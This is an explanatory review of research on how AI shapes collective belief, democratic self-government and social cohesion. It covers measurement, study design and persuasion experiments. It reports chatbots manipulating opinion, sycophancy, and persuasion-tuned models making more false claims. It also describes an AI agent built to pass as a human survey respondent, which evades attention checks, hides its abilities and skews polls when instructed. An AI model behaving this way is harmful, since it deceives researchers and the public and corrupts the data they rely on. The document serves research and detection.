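# How AI affects collective belief, democratic self-government and social cohesion, and how to assess it

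## What collective belief, collective autonomy and social cohesion mean

Artificial intelligence can change how whole populations form beliefs, make common decisions and get on with one another. Most of the concern today is about language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. A chatbot is a language model that people converse with. More than a billion people now use one every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Researchers divide the study of these effects into collective belief formation, collective autonomy and social cohesion.

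Collective belief formation is how a population comes to hold, share and revise its beliefs. For example, a town may begin to wonder whether its tap water is safe. Residents read the local paper, talk to neighbours and hear from the water company, and some of them ask a chatbot. After a few weeks most of the town holds a view, which may be right or wrong and may or may not change when new test results arrive. Philosophers use the word "epistemic" for questions about knowledge and belief, such as how people came to a view and whether it is true.

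Collective autonomy is a group's ability to form its own aims, make its own decisions and change them later. The town has it if residents can decide, through a vote or a council they control, to pay for a new treatment works, and can later drop the plan if it proves a waste. If the council bought a system that set water prices, and nobody at the town hall could explain or replace it, the town would have lost some autonomy even if the prices were fair.

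Social cohesion is the trust, goodwill and contact that let people in a society live and act together. In the town, one sign of it is that people who voted for the treatment works still lend a ladder to a neighbour who voted against it. People can argue about water for years and stay on good terms, so disagreement alone is not a sign of low cohesion.

These things can change independently, and even in opposite directions. A chatbot that gave every resident the same correct answer about the water would improve the town's beliefs, but it might also give neighbours fewer occasions to talk.

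### Two accounts of collective autonomy

Collective autonomy needs more explaining than the other terms, because it comes from two literatures that mean somewhat different things by it.

In political theory, the root idea is self-determination. The United Nations General Assembly declared in 1970 that all peoples have the right "freely to determine, without external interference, their political status". It is less clear why that right matters. *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (Stilz, 2015) compares three answers, using the end of colonial rule as the test case. On the instrumentalist theory, colonial rule was wrong because it governed people unjustly. On the democratic view, it was wrong because subject peoples had no democratic representation. The associative view, as Stilz describes it, is that colonial rule was wrong because people could not affirm the political institutions their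 rulers had imposed on them.

Stilz writes about colonialism, but the same disagreement applies to AI. Suppose a government lets an AI system divide up its health budget, and the system does it well. An instrumentalist will have little to object to. A defender of the democratic view will ask whether elected representatives can still overrule the system, and an associative theorist will ask whether citizens recognise the arrangement as their own. Assessing such a system only by its results assumes the instrumentalist view.

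Self-determination also requires a group that can make decisions. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, draws a parallel between organised groups and AI systems because both are non-human agents that pursue goals and make a difference to the social world. A town council, unlike the people waiting at a bus stop, can follow a policy for years while its members come and go. Procedures such as votes, minutes, elections and courts make the difference, and AI can strengthen or weaken them without changing any one person's mind. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023), in *Merging Minds*, observe that scholars tend to extend concepts such as autonomy and responsibility from individuals to groups, but doubt that this will work for technologies that link brains directly. Chatbots pose a milder version of the problem, but people who each decide freely still do not automatically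 form a public that governs itself.

Social psychologists start from how members of a group feel. In *Collective Autonomy*, Kachanoff, Gray and colleagues (2021) write that people experience "collective autonomy restriction" when they believe that other groups want to stop their own group from freely expressing its identity and determining its behaviour. Examples in *From collective restriction to critical action* (2026) include laws on who may marry and France's ban on the hijab. In *The Chains on All My People Are the Chains on Me*, Kachanoff, Taylor and colleagues (2019) concluded from four studies that such restriction also undermines members' personal autonomy and well-being. Later studies, summarised in *From collective restriction to critical action*, linked the feeling of restriction to lower well-being among cultural groups in the United States and India, and to more support for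 collective action and less willingness to defend the existing social order among Black Americans. These later findings are correlations, so they don't show what causes what.

Kachanoff and colleagues also propose that groups seek power and status because they believe they need both to keep their autonomy. If that is right, a linguistic minority that thinks foreign chatbots are crowding out its language may well respond politically, whether or not they are.

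The theorists ask who actually has control, while the psychologists ask who feels controlled. For AI, this difference matters most when a system steers people without disclosing it. People whose opinions a chatbot has shifted without their noticing will not report any restriction in a survey. Checking only formal institutions would miss a different problem, where everyone in a country has a vote but one community is convinced that the vote no longer counts for anything.

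### Why effects on individuals do not add up

Even if researchers knew exactly how a chatbot affects each user, they could not find its effect on society by adding up those individual effects.

One reason is that people can share errors. If a thousand residents each ask a different acquaintance about the water, their mistakes will differ and largely cancel out when the town votes. If they all ask the same chatbot and it is wrong, they will all make the same mistake, and the vote won't correct it. The chatbot may well be more accurate than the average acquaintance, leaving each resident better informed, but the town can still make a worse decision. Statisticians can calculate how much accuracy a group loses as its members' errors become more alike.

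A person's choice also changes what other people can learn. A resident asks a chatbot a question she would once have posted on the town's online forum, and gets a good answer. A neighbour who searches the forum next month finds nothing, and the retired chemist who would have corrected a common misunderstanding never sees the question. Nobody suffers a harm they would notice, but the town has less public knowledge than it would have had.

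*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) gives further examples from the academic literature of harm to a society without an identifiable victim. Subtly manipulative political messages could together change an election result without violating any individual's rights. Fake online content could lower general trust without directly harming any one person.

Adding up the effects on individuals can also overstate the collective effect, because rival campaigns may use the same tools and cancel each other out. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with more than 100 expert contributors, points out that people who encounter several competing viewpoints may be less influenced by any one of them.

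### The terms of the experiments

Still, most of the evidence comes from individuals, and the best of it comes from randomised experiments, in which researchers assign participants to different treatments by chance. For example, half the participants might discuss a proposed tax with a chatbot while the other half discuss gardening with it. The gardening group is the control group, which shows how opinions on the tax would have moved anyway. Because participants were assigned at random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be explained by chance must come from the conversation about the tax. A survey of existing users cannot establish cause in this way. If it finds that heavy users of chatbots are lonely, the chatbots may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought out chatbots.

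Researchers often report results in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If agreement with the tax rises from 40% to 50%, it rises by ten percentage points, but by a quarter in relative terms. Confusing the two leads to serious misreadings. The United Nations panel reports that post-training can raise a model's persuasiveness by up to 51%. This is a relative increase, so a chatbot that moved opinion by six points before post-training could move it by about nine afterwards. Post-training is what developers do to a model after its initial training, such as rewarding it for answers that human raters prefer, and it can make two chatbots with the same underlying model behave quite differently.

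Studies also use different questions and scales, so researchers convert results into standard deviations to compare them. The standard deviation measures how widely opinions spread around their average. On a scale from 0 to 100, a five-point shift is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 25, but 0.5 if people nearly agree and the standard deviation is 10.

### Four routes of influence

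The most obvious route is deliberate persuasion, in which a campaign, company or government sets up a chatbot to change minds. The chatbot may argue openly or slip its arguments into conversations about something else. Bengio and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion by honest argument, but acknowledge that researchers disagree about where to draw the line. Some deliberate persuasion arguably benefits the public. In one experiment they cite, 2,190 people had short conversations with a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories. Belief in the theories fell by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect persisted two months later.

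AI can change people's beliefs through ordinary use as an adviser and writing aid, even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,506 people spent five minutes writing about social media with suggestions from a biased AI system. Their opinions moved 13 points towards the suggestions, and fewer than 30% of them detected the bias. Chatbots also tend to agree with users and flatter them (sycophancy), which can harden a mistaken view that a sceptical friend would have questioned. Everyday use also makes difficult subjects in medicine and public health easier to follow. Because so many people ask AI for advice and help with drafts, this route probably has the widest reach of the four.

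AI-made content in public debate reaches people who never use a chatbot. The United Nations panel warns of "epistemic erosion", a gradual weakening of a society's ability to tell truth from falsehood, and of "synthetic consensus", where large amounts of AI-made content imitate broad public agreement. It also describes the "liar's dividend", where a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake because everyone knows that convincing fakes exist. The recorded amounts of AI-made content are modest. Researchers identified 82 deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) of public figures across 38 countries in the year to July 2024, and Bengio and colleagues put the AI-generated share of content flagged as misleading on social media at around 1%. Both figures exclude undetected content, and image and voice generators have improved considerably since.

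Finally, when institutions such as ministries, courts and newspapers hand tasks to AI, they pass on the system's strengths and errors to everyone who depends on them. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues report an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. Skills can also fade. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. Some researchers expect a similar decline among officials who oversee AI systems, but this is so far conjecture. Institutions can also use AI in better ways, for example to help people on opposite sides of a divisive issue discuss it constructively.

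The routes influence one another. For example, a journalist who drafts a newspaper article with a chatbot may reproduce the chatbot's slant, and the next model may train on that article.

### Where official assessments put these concerns

The 2024 taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues was an early attempt to map society-wide risks from general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform many kinds of task. They selected 86 of 1,781 documents and drew from them 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 contributing sources. They took the term "systemic risk" from the European Union's AI Act, where it covers risks from the most capable models that could spread widely enough to affect society as a whole. Their category "Information" comes close to collective belief formation, and "Democracy" overlaps with collective autonomy. Cohesion has no category of its own and falls mostly under "Irreversible change",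 which includes lasting damage to social structures and human relationships. The taxonomy shows which risks academics had written about by 2024, but Uuk and colleagues explicitly did not judge whether any of them was plausible, so it is not evidence that AI erodes democracy.

Bengio and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to December 2025. They classify manipulation as a malicious use, alongside fraud and cyberattacks, and risks to human autonomy as systemic, alongside effects on jobs. They treat it as established that conversations with AI change people's beliefs in laboratory settings, often at least as much as conversations with non-expert humans do. They describe real-world manipulation as documented but not yet widespread. They are unsure how well the laboratory findings on persuasion apply to ordinary life and how years of chatbot use affect a person's judgement, and they note that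 researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in interactions with AI.

The paper uses "autonomy" to mean an individual's capacity to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them. It discusses groups mainly under the evidence gaps, where it calls the build-up of individual effects into wider social damage "highly speculative". That is a fair reading of the evidence. But this classification has no place for a town whose residents all pick up the same unintentional error from one chatbot, because no malicious actor is involved and no resident has lost any autonomy.

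In July 2026, the United Nations panel came closer to treating the three domains together, under the heading that AI "can erode the shared reality". The panel has 40 members (United Nations, 2026) and will publish its first full report in 2027. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the panel's view is not wholly independent of that report.

The panel's tone is more confident. It presents as a finding that false claims from AI persuade as well as true ones, a comparison that Bengio and colleagues had listed as an open question five months earlier. It also says there are documented cases in which deepfakes heavily influenced elections, but its account of those cases is more guarded. It reports that Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election over digital interference, but that the role of platform amplification is one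 of several contested factors.

The panel is even more cautious in its list of evidence gaps. It writes that the pathway from individual use of AI to outcomes such as epistemic erosion, civic participation and social cohesion "remains poorly understood", and that existing studies capture single moments rather than how effects accumulate over time. This is hard to reconcile with its statement elsewhere that epistemic erosion, the liar's dividend and synthetic consensus together "corrode the shared reality" on which democratic deliberation depends. The panel has decent evidence that AI can persuade people and produce convincing fakes, but for now it is only inferring the corrosion of a whole society from that evidence.

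## Choosing what to measure and how large a study must be

To test whether AI is corroding a society's shared reality, researchers first have to decide what they would observe if it were. They can't ask about "collective autonomy" directly in a questionnaire, so they have to pick narrower measures, and their choice can determine the result.

### From concepts to measurements

The simplest measure of a population's beliefs is the share of people who answer a factual question correctly, such as whether the town's tap water meets the legal limit for lead. If researchers also ask how sure people are, they can calculate a Brier score, which is the squared difference between a person's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A resident who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. The share of correct answers does not distinguish such confident mistakes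 from hesitant ones.

A common measure of diversity is D = 1 − Σp², where each p is the share of people giving a particular answer. D is the chance that two people picked at random disagree. If residents split evenly between four plans for the water supply, D is 0.75. If 85% favour one plan and 5% favour each of the others, D falls to 0.27. On a factual question, a fall in D may just mean that more people have learned the truth, so the measure is more useful for open questions such as which plan to adopt.

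To measure whether people's trust in a chatbot matches its reliability, researchers can subtract the share of its wrong answers that people accept from the share of its right answers that they accept. This is better than asking people how much they trust AI, which doesn't show whether they trust it more when it is right. Someone who accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones scores only 10 points, despite trusting the chatbot a great deal.

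Measuring self-government requires records as well as surveys. Researchers can trace what share of a council's agenda came from residents and elected members, and compare the people who vote or attend meetings with the population. They can also count how often decisions match majority opinion. A council that sides with the majority on 14 of 20 issues scores 70%, but it may already share the residents' views, so decisions that change after opinion does are stronger evidence that residents influence it. The council can measure reversibility by timing how long it takes to go back to setting water prices without the software. To measure whether people feel they have control, the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of voters, asks whether they agree that "People like me don't have any say about what the government does".

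The usual measure of affective polarisation is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap is the rating of their own party minus the rating of the other, so someone who rates their own party 75 and the other 20 has a gap of 55. It's worth reporting both ratings, because the gap can grow when people like their own party more, even if their rating of the other hasn't changed. To measure trust in strangers, the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey, asks whether "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". Time-use surveys measure how many minutes people spent in company by asking them to go through the previous day and say who was with them during each activity.

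### What each design can show

| Design | What researchers do | What they can learn | What they cannot learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey experiment | Assign people by chance to a chatbot conversation or a control task, then ask their views | Whether the conversation changed the views people state | Whether people would have had that conversation in ordinary life |
| Field experiment | Assign people by chance to receive something in daily life, such as access to a chatbot | Effects amid distractions and competing messages | Effects on people outside the study, or effects slower than the study |
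| Before-and-after comparison around a model release | Compare a population before and after, ideally alongside one without access | Changes across a whole population | What caused the change, if other things changed too |
| Usage logs | Analyse records of real conversations | What people ask, and how often | What those people would have believed otherwise |
| Simulation | Let equations or AI agents stand in for people | What follows from a set of assumptions | Whether the assumptions are true |

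Logs can correct what people report about themselves. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, surveyed 2,500 workers on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. About 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study, and an indirect method that hid individual answers gave an estimate of 14%. But among 408 workers who donated their ChatGPT histories, the histories showed that 68% had used it to help with a study. All of these workers used ChatGPT weekly, compared with about 63% of those surveyed, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap. However, most donors also used other AI services, whose records Sehgal and colleagues did not collect, and the ChatGPT histories don't show what a worker finally submitted.

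Some researchers now use language models as a cheap substitute for people in surveys. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, warns that the resulting estimates stereotype groups and understate disagreement. They are especially unsuitable for studying whether AI reduces the diversity of opinion, because the method itself understates that diversity.

### The small effects of ordinary campaigning

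Research on political campaigns gives an idea of how large an effect to expect. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 survey experiments run during the 2016 American presidential race, with 49 advertisements and 34,000 people. Some participants watched campaign advertisements, while the control group watched one for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved ratings of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. Vote choice moved by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly.

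Effects in single weeks looked much larger, with estimates ranging from nearly −0.5 points to +0.43. The *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* supply the +0.43 figure and correct eight numbers in the article but none of its conclusions. Most of the variation was sampling noise. If journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen four striking effects and probably several theories to explain them. The same could easily happen with small, scattered chatbot experiments.

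Participants in these experiments watched an advertisement and answered questions right afterwards, whereas real voters can throw a leaflet away. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own on door-to-door canvassing. Their best estimate is that campaign contact has zero effect on candidate choice in general elections. Contact many months before an election sometimes changed minds, but the change faded before voting day. Rival campaigns could not have cancelled out the effect, because they did not know which individuals were in the treatment group.

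Campaigns did have effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them. AI should therefore be compared with other forms of persuasion on the same kind of issue. If a chatbot shifts opinion on an unfamiliar water tax by five points, the fair comparison is with a leaflet or a canvasser arguing about the same tax, not with a presidential campaign.

### How many people a study needs

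*Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared* (Lehr, 1992) gives a rule simple enough for mental arithmetic. Each group needs about 16s²/d² people, where s is the standard deviation and d is the difference to detect. If d is measured in standard deviations, this becomes 16/d². The rule assumes the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists.

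The number 16 comes from the standard error, the typical amount by which chance alone moves the difference between two groups. With n people in each group, the standard error is s√(2/n). A result is significant if it exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. For a study to find a significant result 80% of the time, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in total. Setting d = 2.8s√(2/n) and solving for n gives 15.7s²/d², and Lehr rounds 15.7 up to 16.

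Suppose opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25. An effect of 0.36 standard deviations is then a shift of nine points, and the rule gives 16/0.36², or about 123 people per group. An effect of 0.034 is a shift of less than one point and requires 16/0.034², or about 13,800 per group. Political advertisements can have effects this small. If ratings of presidential candidates have a standard deviation of about 1.5 on a five-point scale, which is a plausible guess, the average advertisement tested by Coppock and colleagues had an effect of about 0.03 standard deviations.

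A study that is too small can be misleading as well as inconclusive. With 120 people per group and a true effect of 0.034, researchers would get a significant result only about 6% of the time, barely more often than if there were no effect. To be significant, the estimate would have to be at least 0.25, about seven times the true effect.

For percentages, s² is p(1 − p), where p is the share of people choosing an answer. To detect a shift of 0.7 percentage points in a close race, a study needs about 82,000 people per group, more than twice as many as took part in all 59 advertising experiments combined. The non-significant result for vote choice is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about two percentage points, so it does not show that advertisements win no votes.

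Researchers can reduce these numbers by measuring each person's opinion both before and after the treatment. Much of the spread in opinion comes from lasting differences between people, which the first measurement lets researchers subtract. If the two measurements have a correlation of r, the required number of people is multiplied by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.8 reduces the requirement from 13,600 people per group to about 4,900, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to about 2,600.

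Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared designs in six studies and found that measuring opinions before the treatment as well as after it tended to give the same results with much greater precision. This eases an old worry that people who had just stated an opinion would stick to it. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the gain assumes the design loses no participants. If the two measurements correlate at only 0.5, losing a quarter of participants between the surveys would cancel it.

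When an outcome describes a community rather than a person, studying more residents can't make up for having too few communities. A researcher who gives one chatbot to 10,000 people in one town and another chatbot to 10,000 people in the next has only one measurement of diversity per chatbot, and the towns may have differed anyway. For effects on diversity or on how councils decide, the rule of 16 applies to the number of towns. Very few studies could include 123 towns per group, which is one reason the evidence on individuals is so much better than the evidence on societies.

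### Separating AI from social media and older trends

Some troubles that people now attribute to AI began long before it. Kalla and Broockman wrote in 2017 that affective polarisation had been lower in earlier decades, and ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

A before-and-after comparison has to allow for such trends. Suppose the thermometer gap between parties rose from 40 to 44 points in the two years before a model's release, and from 44 to 49 in the two years after. The old trend would account for four of the last five points. If the gap also rose by five points in a similar country where the model was unavailable, the remaining point can't be attributed to the model either.

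The effects of social media are harder to separate from those of chatbots, because many people use both and feeds now contain AI-made posts. Researchers could randomly assign people to four groups: one pauses chatbot use, one pauses social media, one pauses both, and one carries on as usual. They could then estimate each effect separately and see whether the two reinforce each other, although detecting such an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size. People who pause chatbot use would still read AI-written posts and news, so the experiment would measure the effect of a person's own chatbot use but not the effect of living in a society where many people use chatbots.

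### When AI answers the survey

Most of these studies rely on online surveys, which AI can now fill in. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completes surveys without human help. It gives a language model an invented age, income, education and party, keeps track of earlier answers, and types at a human pace with plausible mistakes. The agent failed 10 of 6,000 attempts at attention checks, the questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that would have exposed unusual abilities, such as reciting the Constitution.

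Adding an instruction to favour one party skewed the agent's answers on presidential approval, voting and the feeling thermometer, while its stated party stayed the same. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls, averaging about 1,600 respondents each, from the last week of the 2024 presidential race. In two versions of a study about military strikes, the model correctly identified the researchers' purpose 85% and 96% of the time, so agents might also distort experiments by producing whatever result a researcher seemed to expect.

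Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey, not that it can join a panel and keep up a credible identity for months. They also criticise him for withholding his code. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, and one co-author works for Prolific, which has an obvious interest in the question. But their distinction is sound, and later studies have tried to measure how common such agents are.

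The first estimates of how many survey responses came from AI were low. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded that study too, and Westwood complained that outsiders could not check its detection tool.

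In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published their materials and tried their tests for AI on 211 people in person before using them online. The in-person trial mattered because some tests flagged many humans as AI. Among the verified humans, 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, about 20% on Qualtrics and 41% on Mechanical Turk. These rates don't directly count AI agents, since a person who pastes in an answer can also fail. The most effective test was based on typing, and another used instructions hidden in transparent text that only a machine would read.

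Six purpose-built agents whose designers had not seen the tests were caught every time. A seventh, whose designer knew the tests, was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, when the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would use it to earn money. Their result is less reassuring about political manipulation, because running 52 fake respondents would cost about $324, though the attacker would still need accounts that a panel accepted and invited.

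A more ordinary problem is that some participants consult a chatbot on a few questions. Sehgal and colleagues found visible AI assistance in only 1% of 712,930 submissions to Prolific studies, with no detectable increase over more than three years. Just 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assistance. But more than half of the assisted submissions contained AI answers to subjective questions, such as those about attitudes, which studies of collective belief need people to answer for themselves.

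How much this matters depends on the study. In an experiment, if the treatment doesn't affect 10% of answers, an effect of 0.40 standard deviations shrinks to 0.36, and the study needs about 23% more people to detect it as reliably. At 1% contamination the loss is negligible. Random assignment spreads fake respondents evenly between groups, so they mostly shrink an effect rather than create a false one, unless they guess the hypothesis. Surveys that track trends don't have this protection. If more people let chatbots answer for them each year, these surveys could show opinions converging while people's real opinions stayed just as varied. An assessor could easily mistake that for an effect of AI on belief.

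Screening only partly solves the problem. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three methods for Pew on a survey of 11,114 Americans from November 2024. Trap questions flagged 18% of respondents, including people who claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Removing the flagged respondents improved the data, but Westwood's agent never failed questions of this kind. Matching respondents to voter records made the data slightly worse, mainly because it removed honest people who preferred not to give their names. Only 1% of the written answers looked AI-generated, so most of the bogus respondents in that survey were probably human.

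Commercial agents sometimes reveal that they are not human. In the 270 trials reported in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), some refused because surveys ask for personal opinions. Others may answer in ways that people don't. *Just Be Human* (2026) proposes detecting agents by their lack of human cognitive biases, and tests the idea on a copy of Westwood's answering system. The copy chose "I don't know" at least once for 84 of its invented people, while no human ever chose it. The researchers removed the option because it would have made detection too easy.

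But designers of agents can also learn from any published test what to avoid. Surveys that choose participants at random, rather than letting them sign up, are much better protected. According to *Public Opinion Trends in American Society*, worries about AI respondents become "virtually nonexistent" in the face-to-face interviews of the ANES and the GSS. Such interviews are expensive, but researchers can use them to check whether a trend in cheaper online data is real.

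## Measuring what one persuasive conversation does

Most experiments on AI persuasion follow the same steps as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agreed with a statement about British politics. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to a chatbot told to persuade them of one side, or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations could run from two to ten turns, and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Then everyone rated the statement again.

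The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end. It averaged 9.4 points, and 15.2 among people who initially disagreed with the statement.

These effects are points on a rating scale, although Hackenburg and colleagues call them percentage points. An average effect of nine could mean that everyone moved by nine points, or that a tenth of people moved by 90 and the rest not at all. It doesn't mean that nine people in every hundred changed sides.

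In one of the three experiments, the researchers contacted participants again a month later. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained, so a nine-point shift would have shrunk to three or four points. Fewer than 4% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a group. Dropout differed somewhat between groups, which can bias a comparison, but the main results held when the researchers assumed that the missing people had not changed their minds.

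Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation moved people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word persuasive text by the same model, an advantage of about three points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. Small studies could easily miss a three-point difference, since by Lehr's rule a study needs about 1,100 people per group to detect it reliably if the standard deviation is 25.

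### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Personalisation added 0.43 points on average to a chatbot's persuasive effect in tests by Hackenburg and colleagues, and no method they tried added more than one. This bears on the common worry that AI will persuade voters by profiling them. In the simplest method, the chatbot received the participant's first rating and their written reasons for it. In others, the researchers trained models on data that also included age, party and other personal details. The result only covers the value of having information about a person beforehand, because any chatbot can adapt to what the person types during the conversation.

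Larger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Post-training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart, while the researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points.

The researchers also post-trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change a person's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of one small, freely downloadable model from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The headline figure that post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% comes from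 gains of this size. For commercial models, which their developers had already post-trained heavily, the same method added only about 0.6 points. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect.

The chatbots' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. Each chatbot received one of eight strategies at random, including storytelling and moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own values. The most persuasive strategy told the model to use facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing did worse than the basic instruction.

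Hackenburg and colleagues think factual claims explain most of these differences. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all the conditions they tested.

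The researchers did not randomise the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts may also change a chatbot's tone. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the eight strategies was 0.76, but the data are compatible with values from 0.05 to 0.99. Other experiments also suggest that content matters. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes one in which AI arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. The effect therefore does not depend on people deferring to a machine.

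### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of claims did.

The share of accurate claims fell as persuasion rose. When instructed to use facts, GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The post-training that raised the newer GPT-4o's persuasiveness by 3.5 points also cut its share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points.

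This does not mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. David Rand, who co-wrote the study, suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more factual claims eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts making things up, according to AIhub. Two results fit this explanation. Among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. And telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. The second test is weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

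The researchers also estimated the effect of a chatbot that combined the most persuasive model, instructions, personalisation and post-training. It would move people by 15.9 points on average and make about 22 claims per conversation. Of these, 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one per conversation in the average condition. Even if the inaccurate claims don't make the chatbot more persuasive, people may still believe them.

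### Three elections and a ballot measure

People's views on policy statements are easier to change than their votes, because party loyalty makes votes harder to shift. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on votes directly in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The chatbots were instructed to be respectful and factual, and to tailor their arguments to the person. The researchers ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

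In the American experiment, a conversation raised support for the chatbot's candidate by two to three points on a scale of 0 to 100, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on this study and the one by Hackenburg and colleagues. The candidate's opponents moved most. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Conversations about policy persuaded people more than conversations about personality.

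Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The table compares people who talked to the named candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Election | Chatbot supported | Gap in share voting for that candidate, in percentage points | Gap in supporters' stated likelihood of voting, in points |
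|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 (1.8 to 4.4) | 2.1 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | 2.2 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) | No significant effect |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) | No significant effect |
| Poland, first round | Trzaskowski | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) | 4.4 |
| Poland, first round | Nawrocki | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) | No significant effect |

These gaps combine the effects of two chatbots that pulled people in opposite directions. When the same people are compared before and after the conversation, Harris gained 2.1 percentage points from the chatbot arguing for her, and Trump gained 1.4 from the one arguing for him. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre.

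The effects were clearly larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States. This may be because Americans had already heard almost everything about Harris and Trump, but the experiments also differed in timing and in the models they used. In Massachusetts, chatbots arguing about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved opinion by more than ten points. This fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that ordinary campaigning has more effect when voters have no party label to guide them.

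About a third of the American effect remained after a month, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found for policy issues. Lin and colleagues also told some chatbots not to use facts, which cut their persuasive power by more than half, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Without facts, the gain in stated votes for Poilievre fell from 7.2 to 2.5 percentage points, but the gains for Carney and the two Polish candidates did not fall significantly.

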